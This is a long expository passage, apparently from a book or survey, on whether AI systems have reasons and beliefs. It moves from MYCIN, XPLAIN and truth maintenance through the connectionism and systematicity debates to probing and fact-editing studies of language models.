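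MYCIN recorded hardly any of its strategy either. Rule 535 links alcoholism to certain kinds of bacterial meningitis, and one of its conditions is that the patient is over 17. This condition comes before the one about alcoholism so that MYCIN won't ask whether a small child drinks. In a printed explanation, however, the patient's age looks like part of the medical evidence. The order in which MYCIN tried the rules for a goal had no rationale at all. It followed the rule numbers, which reflected the order in which people had entered the rules. If MYCIN asked about alcoholism before steroids, it did so only because rule 535 has a lower number than rule 543.

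Clancey found that MYCIN's rules had four kinds of justification:

- **Identification.** A Gram-negative, anaerobic rod may be *Bacteroides*, because those are properties of that group.
- **Cause.** Steroids make certain infections more likely.
- **Facts about the world.** A male patient is not pregnant.
- **Definitions in medicine.** If a patient took a drug by mouth and the gut absorbs it poorly, he did not receive it adequately, because "adequately" means that enough of it reached the body.

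MYCIN stored all of these as if-then rules, without labelling which kind each one was. The certainty factors were ambiguous too. In causal rules, they generally combined judgements of how probable a diagnosis was and how much it would matter to overlook it. A factor of 0.4 for *E. coli* could therefore be partly a reason to believe that the bacterium was present and partly a reason to treat the patient for it just in case, and nobody could separate the two by reading the rule.

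Clancey also wrote a program that gave better explanations of MYCIN's 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis by relating each rule to the stages of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and produces symptoms. It explained the alcoholism rule on the grounds that drinking can let organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs and lowers the patient's defences. This supports the rule, but MYCIN never went through these stages when it made a diagnosis. Clancey considered rewriting the rules so that it would, but noted that doctors often can't confirm such a stage directly and infer it from the diagnosis rather than using it to reach one.

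An explanation can also satisfy people without being true. Medical students used to learn that low glucose in the fluid around the brain is a sign of bacterial meningitis because the bacteria eat the glucose. Biologists have since discredited this account, but Clancey notes that it still helps students remember the rule.

### XPLAIN and the recorded justification

William Swartout encountered the same problem in the Digitalis Advisor, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis. The drug is difficult to prescribe because a helpful dose is not much smaller than a poisonous one. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) describes an early version that translated its own code into English. When a user asked why the program needed the patient's blood calcium level, it displayed that its top goal was to begin therapy, that this involved checking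 sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. It did not explain what calcium has to do with digitalis. Swartout compares such a program to someone who bakes a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

In the spring of 1979, Swartout asked medical students and fellows to use the digitalis dosing program and ask him their questions aloud. One of them asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. He could answer because he knew the medicine behind the code, but the program could not have given that reason.

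His solution was to have another program write the advisor and keep a record of why it wrote each part. This system, XPLAIN, started with two bodies of knowledge. The domain model contained facts about causes and effects, and the domain principles were general methods for getting things done. XPLAIN used them to write the part of the advisor that guards against overdoses:

1. It divided the goal of administering digitalis into smaller goals, one of which was to anticipate poisoning.
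2. For this goal it found a principle that applies to any drug. If something about a patient adds to a dangerous effect of the drug, the program should check for it and reduce the dose when it is present.
3. It searched the domain model for cases that fitted the principle. Low potassium and high calcium each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker. Digitalis does so too, and the result can be a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat called ventricular fibrillation.
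4. It wrote a check for low potassium and another for high calcium, and stored the principle and the matching facts with the record of how it had produced the code.

XPLAIN also had to decide what the advisor should do for a patient with both conditions. It checked in the domain model that neither condition caused the other and that their effects added up, since otherwise the advisor might reduce the dose twice for a single problem.

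In one of Swartout's examples, the finished program finds a calcium level of 13, above its threshold of 11, so it multiplies the dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20. When a user asks why it needs the potassium level, it describes potassium's effect on the heart and the risk of fibrillation.

Rebuilding the program this way exposed a medical mistake. The old advisor had treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as making patients more sensitive to digitalis, and had multiplied their dose by 0.67. But myxedema did not meet XPLAIN's requirement that the effects be additive. When Swartout and his colleagues consulted the medical literature, they found that myxedema slows the kidneys' removal of digitalis, so the drug accumulates. The old advisor should have accounted for myxedema when calculating how fast the drug leaves the body. It could accurately print every step of its adjustment, but the printout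 would not have shown that the adjustment was wrong.

XPLAIN's justifications can more plausibly be called the program's reasons than explanations added later, because they helped to produce the code. But the advisor does not use them to calculate a dose, so deleting them would not change the doses it recommends. The advisor is like a doctor who learned the reason for a rule as a student and now applies the rule from habit, except that the doctor may still recall the reason when a case looks odd.

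The record must also end at claims that it does not justify. XPLAIN could cite the link between potassium and the heartbeat but not the evidence for it, because Swartout had entered the link directly into the domain model. When XPLAIN needed numerical weights, it prompted the developer for them, so it could not give medical grounds for the numbers. It also could not explain why it treated two effects as additive, although Swartout acknowledged that this is a medical question and that doctors should be able to get an answer.

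### Beliefs that lose their support

Neither MYCIN's printed rules nor XPLAIN's justifications were designed to handle a premise that the program accepts and later has to give up. Jon Doyle, also at MIT, addressed this problem in *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979). His system works alongside a reasoning program, which passes it each new conclusion with a justification. The system keeps track of which beliefs depend on which.

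A justification in Doyle's system consists mainly of two lists. The in-list, I, contains beliefs that must hold, and the out-list, O, contains beliefs that must not. If B is the set of everything the program currently believes, the justification is valid when

I ⊆ B and O ∩ B = ∅

Each justification has two lists of beliefs, and it is valid when everything on the first list is "in" and everything on the second is "out". A belief is in if it has at least one valid justification and out if it has none. The system does not let a belief support itself through a circle of other beliefs. A justification with two empty lists is always valid, and the belief it supports is called a premise. A belief that depends on another belief being out is called an assumption.

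Suppose a program that prescribes antibiotics assumes that a patient is an adult unless it has evidence to the contrary. The table shows its beliefs before and after a nurse enters the patient's age.

| Belief | In-list | Out-list | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The patient is seven. | none | none | out (no justification yet) | in |
| 2. The patient is a child. | 1 | none | out | in |
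| 3. The patient is an adult. | none | 2 | in | out |
| 4. Tetracycline is permitted. | 3 | none | in | out |

At first the program has no information about the patient's age, so belief 2 is out. This makes the justification for belief 3 valid, and belief 4 follows from belief 3. When the nurse enters the age, belief 1 receives a justification with two empty lists and becomes a premise. Belief 2 comes in, which invalidates the justification for belief 3. Belief 3 goes out, and so does belief 4, which has no other support. If the nurse has made a typing error and removes the entry, beliefs 3 and 4 come back in. The program does not have to derive them again, because the system kept their justifications.

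When belief 4 goes out, the program has no valid justification for believing that tetracycline is permitted. To believe that tetracycline is forbidden, it would need a separate justification, perhaps with belief 2 on its in-list. If two beliefs contradict each other, Doyle's system traces their justifications back to the assumptions behind them and withdraws one of those assumptions.

MYCIN let a user ask for a reason. Doyle's system adds a way to revise conclusions when a reason fails, and it records which beliefs each conclusion depends on. But it doesn't check whether the beliefs on an in-list support the conclusion. If a programmer replaced "The patient is an adult" with "The patient owns a bicycle", the system would permit tetracycline for patients who own a bicycle and withdraw permission if a patient turned out not to own one.

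A programmer could include the real reason by putting "The patient's teeth are still forming" on the out-list for belief 4. The program could then cite the teeth in its explanation. Somebody would still have to supply the grounds for connecting teeth with tetracycline, and a further exception for children whose lives are in danger.

People rarely keep such records. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that we usually forget our original grounds for a belief and that remembering them all would be impractical. He discussed experiments in which people kept believing things about themselves after learning that the evidence had been made up. In this respect, beliefs in Doyle's system must meet a stricter standard than human beliefs generally do.

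### Does the program need to know why its rules are right?

Philosophers sometimes use "warrant" for whatever entitles a reasoner to move from premises to a conclusion. MYCIN's warrant for refusing tetracycline to a seven-year-old was that the drug can harm developing bones and teeth, a fact its developers had left out of the program. One could conclude that the child's age was only a cause of the refusal, not MYCIN's reason for it.

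Clancey's observations of doctors are a reason not to draw that conclusion so quickly. When he and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or took so long that the explanation clearly hadn't been part of their thinking. Any warrant can also be explained in more detail. The explanation of the tetracycline rule soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds, which few doctors consider before prescribing. If people needed the whole warrant in order to have a reason, hardly anyone would ever have one.

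Boghossian's account of inference requires a reasoner to take the premises to justify the conclusion, so it would not count MYCIN as inferring, because MYCIN contained no warrant for the rule. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's more lenient account would not exclude it for this reason. A doctor who has forgotten the chemistry behind the rule can still draw on her other beliefs about teeth, children and death when the rule gives a terrible result. MYCIN had no such beliefs, so only the people who maintained it could reconsider the rule.

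When Clancey reorganised MYCIN's rules into a new system called NEOMYCIN, he needed many hours with the people who had written them to work out what the rules and their conditions were for. He had first thought of a rule's support as an objective record of why it was correct. By 1993 he regarded it as a design rationale, which should describe how an earlier version had failed in use and which people would have to rewrite as circumstances changed. He had once labelled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but now thought a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know".

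## Distributed states and whether any of them is a separate belief

MYCIN's developers could delete Rule 37 without changing the other 199 rules, and they could check whether the program had used it for a particular patient. A trained neural network has no list of rules like this. In the 1980s, researchers known as connectionists proposed networks as models of the human mind, and philosophers began to ask whether anything in a network corresponds to a single belief. A person can acquire a belief, forget it or reason from it while her other beliefs stay the same. If a network has no states like that, it is hard to see how it could draw a conclusion for one reason rather than another.

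### Computing below the level of concepts

Symbolic AI had modelled expertise as the unconscious use of rules. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, accepted that a novice in physics consciously follows rules one at a time, much as a symbolic program does, but he thought that an expert's intuition, like perception or fluent speech, is a numerical process in a network. The concepts a person uses to describe the task correspond to patterns of activation over many units. A single unit stands for something finer than a concept, which Smolensky called a subsymbol. He expected descriptions that use concepts to be useful approximations, and held that only a description of the units could be complete and exact.

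His best-known example began as a suggestion from a critic. At a conference in 1984, Zenon Pylyshyn proposed that one could find a network's representation of coffee by taking its representation of a cup with coffee and subtracting that of a cup without coffee. Smolensky tried this with some invented features, which are coarser than real subsymbols would be:

| Feature | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | Difference |
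|---|---|---|---|
| Upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Burnt odour | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid with a flat top | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid with curved sides and bottom | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column represents coffee only as it appears in a cup. Starting from a can with coffee, or a man with coffee, would leave a different pattern. These patterns have a family resemblance, and Smolensky thought they had enough in common for a network to treat them similarly. In a symbolic program, the string "coffee" is the same everywhere and its context consists of the symbols around it, whereas in a network like Smolensky's, the context changes the pattern itself.

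Even so, the network's states still have meaning. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, a critique published the same year, that subsymbols still represent things, only finer-grained ones, and that psychologists in the symbolic tradition had long analysed speech sounds and visual objects into features.

Smolensky's account of stored knowledge makes reasons harder to find. A symbolic program can apply modus ponens to two expressions whatever else it contains, but a connection in a network is only a soft constraint. A positive weight from one unit to another means that if the first is active, the second should tend to be active too, though other connections can override it. According to Smolensky, only the whole set of soft constraints implies anything. A single weight therefore can't serve as a premise. He also acknowledged that nobody can in general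 trace a network's mistake to a particular state. Doyle's truth maintenance system did trace mistakes this way in symbolic programs.

### The case against beliefs in networks

Two years later, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if networks of this kind are the right model of human memory, people have no beliefs. Their argument runs as follows:

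1. **Beliefs, as people ordinarily understand them, have three properties.** They have meanings, they are separate from one another, and each can cause a thought or an action while others remain idle.
2. **Some networks store all their propositions in the same weights.** Each weight helps to store many propositions, and the information about any one proposition is scattered over the network.
3. **Such a network therefore has no state with all three properties.** No part of it represents one proposition and can be active in one inference and idle in the next.
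4. **When a better theory has nothing sufficiently like the things an older theory described, those things do not exist.** Copernicus corrected people's views about the planets, but chemists concluded that phlogiston, the substance that burning was supposed to release, had never existed.
5. **If such networks give the best account of memory, beliefs are like phlogiston.**

Ramsey and his co-authors argued that if the networks were right, beliefs did not exist, but they did not claim that the networks were right. They expected Fodor and Pylyshyn to welcome the argument and conclude from it that connectionism fails, because beliefs do exist.

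They illustrated the first premise with Inspector Clouseau, the film detective. A butler tells Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. Either belief is enough for him to infer that the butler is lying. People ordinarily assume there is a fact about whether he used one belief, the other or both. If a system's stored information can't be divided into separate beliefs, there is no fact about which one led to its conclusion.

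To show what such a system would look like, the three built a small network, Network A, that classified sentences as true or false. It had 16 input units, four hidden units (those between input and output) and one output unit. They coded each sentence as 16 digits, eight for the animal and eight for what it has, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. They trained the network on ten true sentences and six false ones, such as "Fish have fleas", until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It then correctly classified two new sentences, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

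A network of this size, with every unit connected to every unit in the next layer, has 68 weights. It also has five biases, which are fixed numbers that the hidden and output units add to their sums. Many of these weights and biases contribute to every answer. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network used its information about dogs' fur when it judged a sentence about fish.

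They then trained Network B on the same 16 sentences and a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". In a symbolic memory, the extra sentence would be one more entry, but the two networks differed in many places, and none of the differences could be identified as the belief about eggs. Both networks stored the information that dogs have fur, but their weights and units had nothing in common that would make "believes that dogs have fur" a scientifically useful description of both.

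The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because training usually starts from random weights, so two networks trained on exactly the same 16 sentences would also differ in many places. A better test of whether a proposition is separate would be to look for a change to one trained network that alters only that proposition. Researchers later tried this with language models.

### Stored beliefs and active ones

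Ramsey and his co-authors discussed the objection that a network might store propositions separately in some way nobody has noticed. A word processor can scatter a sentence over many memory addresses, and someone who knows the system can still delete just that sentence. They conceded that discovering such a code would seriously undermine their argument, but thought it was up to their critics to show that one was likely.

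Other critics located the separate states in the activations. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. A different sentence produces four different values, so each proposition has its own point in a four-dimensional space. The philosopher Andy Clark defended the related view that a network can have states that correspond to familiar categories even though its individual units and weights do not. He drew on studies of NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. Sorting NETtalk's activation patterns by similarity separates the vowels from the consonants, a distinction nobody had programmed into it.

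Ramsey and colleagues replied that activations don't last. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even while thinking about other things. A network has only one overall pattern of activation at a time, so it can't hold thousands of beliefs as patterns. It does have lasting dispositions to produce patterns, but the same weights underlie all of them, so nobody can say that the disposition concerning the hotel was at work on one occasion and the one concerning the train on another.

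This reply works for stored beliefs, but an intermediate state only has to exist while the system is reaching its conclusion. Lindsey and colleagues found an active pattern for Texas in a language model, and replacing it changed the model's answer. Such a pattern can be a separate step even though the model stores its geography in overlapping weights. Network A had no such steps. It classified each sentence it received as true or false without inferring one proposition from another, so it could not have done what Clouseau did even if its beliefs had been stored separately.

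The inference from networks to the non-existence of beliefs is also open to doubt. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* distinguishes failing to vindicate a common-sense theory from showing it to be false. Its example is quantum physics, which does not vindicate our ordinary view of medium-sized objects but does not show that there are no tables or chairs.

### Thoughts with parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn, by contrast, took it for granted that people have beliefs and argued that networks can't explain how those beliefs are related. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this systematicity and thought all human and animal thinking had it.

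The symbolic explanation is that the thoughts "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" consist of the same parts in a different order. Aydede's *Language of Thought* sets out the two conditions that Fodor and Pylyshyn placed on such a system. The first is that complex representations are built from simpler ones, and their meaning depends on what those parts mean and how they are arranged. The second is that operations on a representation are sensitive to that arrangement. Modus ponens meets the second condition because it applies by shape alone. A network with a single unit for each thought could easily have the unit for "John loves Mary" and lack the one for "Mary loves John".

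Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that connectionists can't explain systematicity with networks that lack structured representations. If a network does have them and processes them according to their structure, they argued, it is only another way of building a symbolic system, much as a computer with quite different basic operations can run a Pascal program. Connectionism would then describe the hardware of thought and add nothing to the theory of reasoning.

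### Binding names to roles

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, responded with a method for storing structured expressions as patterns in which every unit can take part in representing every constituent. It represents a sentence by binding each name to a role. Suppose that the names and roles are these pairs of numbers:

- John = (1, 1)
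- Mary = (1, −1)
- lover = (1, 1)
- loved = (1, −1)

John and the lover role have the same numbers, but this causes no confusion, because the names supply the rows of the result and the roles supply the columns. The tensor product of two lists of numbers, written ⊗, contains every product of a number from the first list and a number from the second. To represent "John loves Mary", the network binds John to the role of lover and Mary to the role of loved, and adds the results:

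John ⊗ lover = [[1, 1], [1, 1]]

Mary ⊗ loved = [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]

Sum = [[2, 0], [0, 2]]

The inner brackets are the rows. Four units with activations of 2, 0, 0 and 2 can hold the whole sentence. For "Mary loves John", the names change roles:

Mary ⊗ lover = [[1, 1], [−1, −1]]

John ⊗ loved = [[1, −1], [1, −1]]

Sum = [[2, 0], [0, −2]]

The two sentences have different patterns, although they use the same names and roles. We can find the lover in the first sentence by multiplying each row by the lover role, number by number, and adding the products. The first row gives 2×1 + 0×1 = 2, and the second gives 0×1 + 2×1 = 2. Dividing both results by 2, which is 1² + 1², gives (1, 1), the pattern for John. The same steps with the loved role give 2 and −2, which become (1, −1), the pattern for Mary. In the second sentence, this procedure gives Mary as the lover and John as the loved.

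The recovery is exact because the two roles are perpendicular, which means that multiplying them number by number and adding the products gives 1×1 + 1×(−1) = 0. A third role, such as the place where John met Mary, would need longer lists, because two dimensions have no third direction perpendicular to both. Smolensky showed that a network can recover the parts exactly until the structure exceeds its capacity, after which accuracy declines gradually.

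A network that uses this method can represent "Mary loves John" whenever it can represent "John loves Mary", because it needs nothing new. In *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, Guarini uses Smolensky's method to argue that connectionists can explain systematicity without implementing a symbolic system.

### Must the parts be causes?

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin rejected this solution in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991). They held that one expression is a classical constituent of another only if it is present whenever the other is. The word "John" is physically present in every written copy of "John loves Mary". In the pattern [[2, 0], [0, 2]], the list for John does not appear separately. The top right number is 0 because John's binding contributes 1 and Mary's contributes −1. In Aydede's reconstruction, their main worry is that absent parts can't cause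 anything, so no process can be sensitive to them. In *Connectionism and the problem of systematicity (continued)* (1997), Fodor compared Smolensky's position to the offer of a free lunch, since the structure was supposed to explain systematicity without being a cause.

Being able to recover a part doesn't show that the system uses it. The same four numbers divide into different parts under different roles. With (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the roles, [[2, 0], [0, 2]] yields (2, 0) and (0, 2), neither of which is anyone's name. Only how later units in the network respond to the pattern can make one division the right one.

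But a process can depend on the parts without extracting them. Suppose the sentence is "John is married to Mary", with the same numbers for the two roles. It follows that Mary is married to John. The network can draw this inference by reversing the signs in the right-hand column, which turns [[2, 0], [0, 2]] into [[2, 0], [0, −2]]. The same operation works for any two names, because it swaps the roles and leaves the names unchanged. Like modus ponens, it applies regardless of subject matter, and it never produces the list for John.

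If a researcher replaced John's contribution with Anna's before this step, the conclusion would be that Mary is married to Anna. John's contribution is therefore a cause of the conclusion by the usual test of intervention. Fodor could answer that the four activations are the only causes. But by that standard, the voltages are the only causes in a symbolic computer, and his own account of how reasons can be causes would face the same problem.

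Aydede considers it an open empirical question whether a network can be fully sensitive to structure without separate parts, and he mentions an experiment in which David Chalmers claimed to have built such a network. But he thinks a network that succeeded would still have a language of thought, because the theory only requires structured representations and processes sensitive to that structure. If he is right, connectionists could show that the parts don't have to be physically present and still not have an alternative to the symbolic theory. This would matter little for the question of reasons, since such a network could have the kind of state that Fodor described, one that both causes the next state and supports it.

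Smolensky designed his representation by hand, and networks that learn from examples need not develop anything like it. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still object that a network can lack systematicity, which they took to be a law of human thought.

### Systematicity in language models

Research on language models complicates both sides of this comparison. In the experiment where Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California, the rest of the model's processing carried on as if it had a role that the names of different U.S. states could fill, which is some evidence for separable parts.

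Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, asked 46 language models and 142 people to choose between two completions for descriptions of everyday situations. In one, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets warmer or colder. People and models usually answered this correctly, but when the soup was on the table instead, both often failed to choose "colder". In another, something is north of Ali, and Ali turns around. It is still north of him, whatever it is, but people were right 64% of the time about distant things, such as cities, and 58% of the time about nearby ones, such as a painting.

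People answered 71% of the questions correctly, compared with 90% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 87% for GPT-5.2. A second group of 70 people tended to repeat their errors when asked the same question again, and some defended them, so inattention is not a good explanation for the errors.

Studdiford and Lupyan then identified units inside language models that responded mainly to the particular content of a situation, and others that responded mainly to its abstract structure. Disturbing the content units disproportionately reduced the match between the models' answers and people's. The models therefore had abstract representations, but their human-like pattern of successes and mistakes depended more on content.

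These results challenge what Fodor and Pylyshyn assume about people more than the logic of their argument. Someone who makes a mistake about the soup can still understand both sentences, so she can entertain related thoughts, but she lacks a rule that she applies regardless of content. The most accurate models matched people's answers less closely, so the finding about content-sensitive units doesn't show how those models get their answers right. If a state leads to the right conclusion about Chicago and the wrong one about a painting, it is unlikely to represent the general principle that turning around doesn't move anything else. It might still be a narrower kind of reason, just as a person can know what happens to soup on a stove without having a theory of heat.

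### One cause for a family of inferences

The British philosopher Martin Davies proposed a way to tell whether a system has a piece of knowledge that nobody has written into it as a sentence. He discussed the conflict between networks and our common-sense view of ourselves as thinkers in *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought*, and set out his account of tacit knowledge in a 1990 article. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies that account to language models.

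The account answers a question W. V. Quine raised about grammar. If several sets of rules fit everything a speaker says, and she can't state any of them, what makes one set the rules she follows? Budding gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers may fit the rule that cats have pointed ears and the rule that cats have slit pupils equally well. So behaviour that fits a rule doesn't settle which rule, if any, the system uses.

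Davies answers this by looking for a common cause. Suppose a system completes "The Eiffel Tower is in", "To see the Eiffel Tower, go to" and many similar phrases with "Paris". It might have memorised each phrase separately, or a single internal state might help cause all of these completions. The system has tacit knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris only in the second case. The two systems can behave identically, but an intervention can distinguish them, because changing a shared state changes the whole family of completions, while changing one memorised answer leaves the others as they were.

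Davies set three conditions:

- The system's inputs and outputs have meanings.
- Inputs that are related in meaning share a common cause of their outputs. He called this causal systematicity.
- Those inputs have a property in common that brings the shared cause into play. He called this syntactic structure, though it has nothing to do with grammar.

He thought that networks with distributed representations would fail the last condition, for the reason Smolensky's coffee example suggests. If the pattern for coffee is different in every context, the input has no single property that could start the same process each time.

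Budding replies that the condition is too strict. Language models turn each word into a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings receive similar lists. She argues that this similarity is enough for related inputs to trigger the same process, even if the inputs have no identical part. Her argument is close to Smolensky's view that a family resemblance among the coffee patterns can do much of what a single symbol does.

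Her evidence that such common causes exist comes from a 2022 method for editing facts in language models, published by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They damaged a model's activations until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored them a few at a time to find which ones brought the answer back, which pointed to certain middle layers. They then changed the weights in one of those layers to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model also gave the new answer to paraphrased questions, and most unrelated facts stayed the same. After a similar edit that moved the tower to Berlin, the model said that people walking there would pass the Brandenburg Gate.

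The comparison between Networks A and B could not provide this kind of test. Ramsey, Stich and Garon conceded that a separate code for propositions would undermine their argument. An edit that changes one fact in many contexts is some evidence of such a code, even in a network that stores its facts in overlapping weights.

Budding calls the evidence preliminary. The edits sometimes failed to carry over to paraphrases or affected unrelated facts. She also reports that Peter Hase and colleagues, who repeated the work in 2023, found that edits worked about as well in places other than the one where the restoring method had located the fact. So a successful edit doesn't prove that the researcher has found where the model stores the fact. A model may keep the same information in several layers, and one unit may help store several facts. Budding's main example, GPT-J, is an early language model,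 and she leaves the question of whether later models are the same to further research.

Even a clear case of tacit knowledge would not settle the question of support. Davies's criterion requires a common cause, but the cause doesn't have to be true or well founded. The edited model's state meets the criterion as well as the original state did, and it leads the model to related false conclusions about how to reach the Eiffel Tower.

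## Intermediate conclusions found inside language models

Someone writing a symbolic program chooses the label "Texas" before the program runs. Researchers studying a language model find a pattern of activations and then decide what to call it, so McDermott's warning about wishful labels applies to their labels too. Such a pattern can be a reason for answering "Austin" only if it means something about Texas, and philosophers disagree about what gives a pattern such meaning.

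### What could make a pattern mean Texas

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet the conditions set by the leading theories of representation. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3 D3". Nobody gave it the rules or described the board. It learned to continue the lists with legal moves, although there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them.

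On informational theories, a state can represent something only if it carries information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that it is raining only if rain is certain given the state and some background conditions. Others require only that the state make rain more probable. Researchers can test for information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from a network's activations alone. Li and colleagues trained probes to tell whether each of the 64 squares on an Othello board was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

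On Fodor's causal theory, a representation must also affect what the system does. Othello-GPT's activations might have recorded only the list of moves, and the probe could have learned the rules during its own training and used them to work out the board. So Li and colleagues edited the activations to change the probe's reading of a square. The model's predictions changed to fit the edited board and included moves that were illegal on the real one.

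Fodor also thought that representations must affect behaviour in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning, and the evidence on this point is mixed. Othello-GPT can identify legal moves even on boards that no legal game could produce, which suggests that it works from the position rather than from remembered games. But later research suggests that it chooses moves using thousands of narrow rules and few general principles.

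Structural theories compare representations to maps. Relations among a system's states should mirror relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances between towns. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found this kind of structure in Llama-2, a family of models trained only on text, whose activations for place names closely match real-world geography. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure alone can't determine what a state refers to, since different things can stand in the same relations. Putnam relied on the same point when he reinterpreted "Texas" as California.

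On a final view, a state means what it has the function of detecting. Goldstein and Levinstein compare training with natural selection, because weights that reduce prediction errors tend to persist. They consider it irrelevant that mutations are random while weight changes are not, since either process sets a standard for working normally.

The Texas pattern fits most of these theories well. Mentioning Dallas activates it, replacing it changes the answer, and it relates to Austin as the California pattern relates to Sacramento. The evidence about its function is more indirect because Lindsey and colleagues examined a finished model and did not observe the pattern forming.

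### Objections from text, training and failure

Harnad's worry about dictionaries seems to apply fully to a model trained only on text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats caused people to write about cats, so a long causal chain connects the model's activations to cats. They add that representation doesn't always require a direct causal link. A barometer reading represents a coming storm, though neither causes the other, because a fall in air pressure causes both.

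The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a hyper-intelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the people using it. When the other person invents a catapult and describes it, they argue, the octopus can't understand the message because it has never encountered one. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm opinion about the octopus, but they point out that it could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. Some evidence suggests that networks can do something similar. When Adam Shai and colleagues trained networks on sequences generated by processes with hidden states, the networks' activations came to track the probability of each hidden state.

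Other sceptics appeal to how language models are trained or to what they get wrong. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine both kinds of argument in *Deflating Deflationism*. A familiar argument from training is that a model can't be reasoning because it only predicts the next word. They argue that this succeeds only if the explanation in terms of prediction competes with the explanation in terms of reasoning and is better.

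Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that explaining a model's output as prediction competes with explaining it as reasoning. An account of someone's neurons doesn't usually rule out an account of her beliefs, and completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both a prediction task and a logic problem. Prediction also isn't clearly the better explanation, because it fits whatever a model outputs and so gives no idea of what the model will do next. They do think an appeal to prediction can work against claims of consciousness, because a model trained on people's descriptions of their experiences would produce similar descriptions whether or not it had experiences.

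In a well-known riddle, a car crash kills a boy's father, and a surgeon then refuses to operate because the boy is "my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Some models still gave this answer when the riddle was altered so that the mother had died in the crash. This mistake is evidence that they had matched the question to a remembered answer, but it doesn't show that they cannot reason, because people make the same kind of mistake. Many people say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although it was Noah who built the Ark.

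Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that it is reasonable to attribute knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models until there is a particular reason not to. This removes some general objections, but researchers still have to examine a model's internals to establish that it has a given belief, or that the belief led to a given answer.

### Probes for truth

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what an internal state would need to be like to count as a belief. They look for a mechanism by which a model marks a sentence as true or false and uses the mark in working out what to write. Suppose researchers have found a candidate and trained a probe to read it. Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

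- **Accuracy.** The probe's readings should mostly be true on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. If its beliefs were mostly false, they could not help to explain why it does so well.
- **Coherence.** The readings should fit together. If the model takes "The cup is to the right of the dog" to be true, it should take "The dog is to the left of the cup" to be true as well, and the denial of either to be false.
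- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading should work for cities, numbers and people's qualifications.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the state when it produces its output, in the way that one relies on a belief.

Accuracy alone is too weak a test because researchers can only check it on settled facts, where being true coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by most Westerners. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. No one knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model that represents it as even should not also represent it as odd. However, a representation of what most Westerners believe could also be fairly coherent.

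An early truth probe failed in this way. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that separated true sentences from false ones with high accuracy. Their sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but none with "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing. It fell even when they had given the probes some training on other negated sentences.

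Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe later attempts to repair the method. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark argue that sufficiently large models do represent truth along a direction in their activations, and that it carries over from one set of sentences to another. Lennart Bürger and colleagues found two directions, one that tracks truth in general and another that also depends on whether the sentence is negated. An invented example with one number for each direction shows how this could mislead a probe:

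| Sentence | General direction | Direction that depends on negation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France. | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Penguins can fly. | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Penguins cannot fly. | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not the capital of France. | −1 | 1 | 0 |

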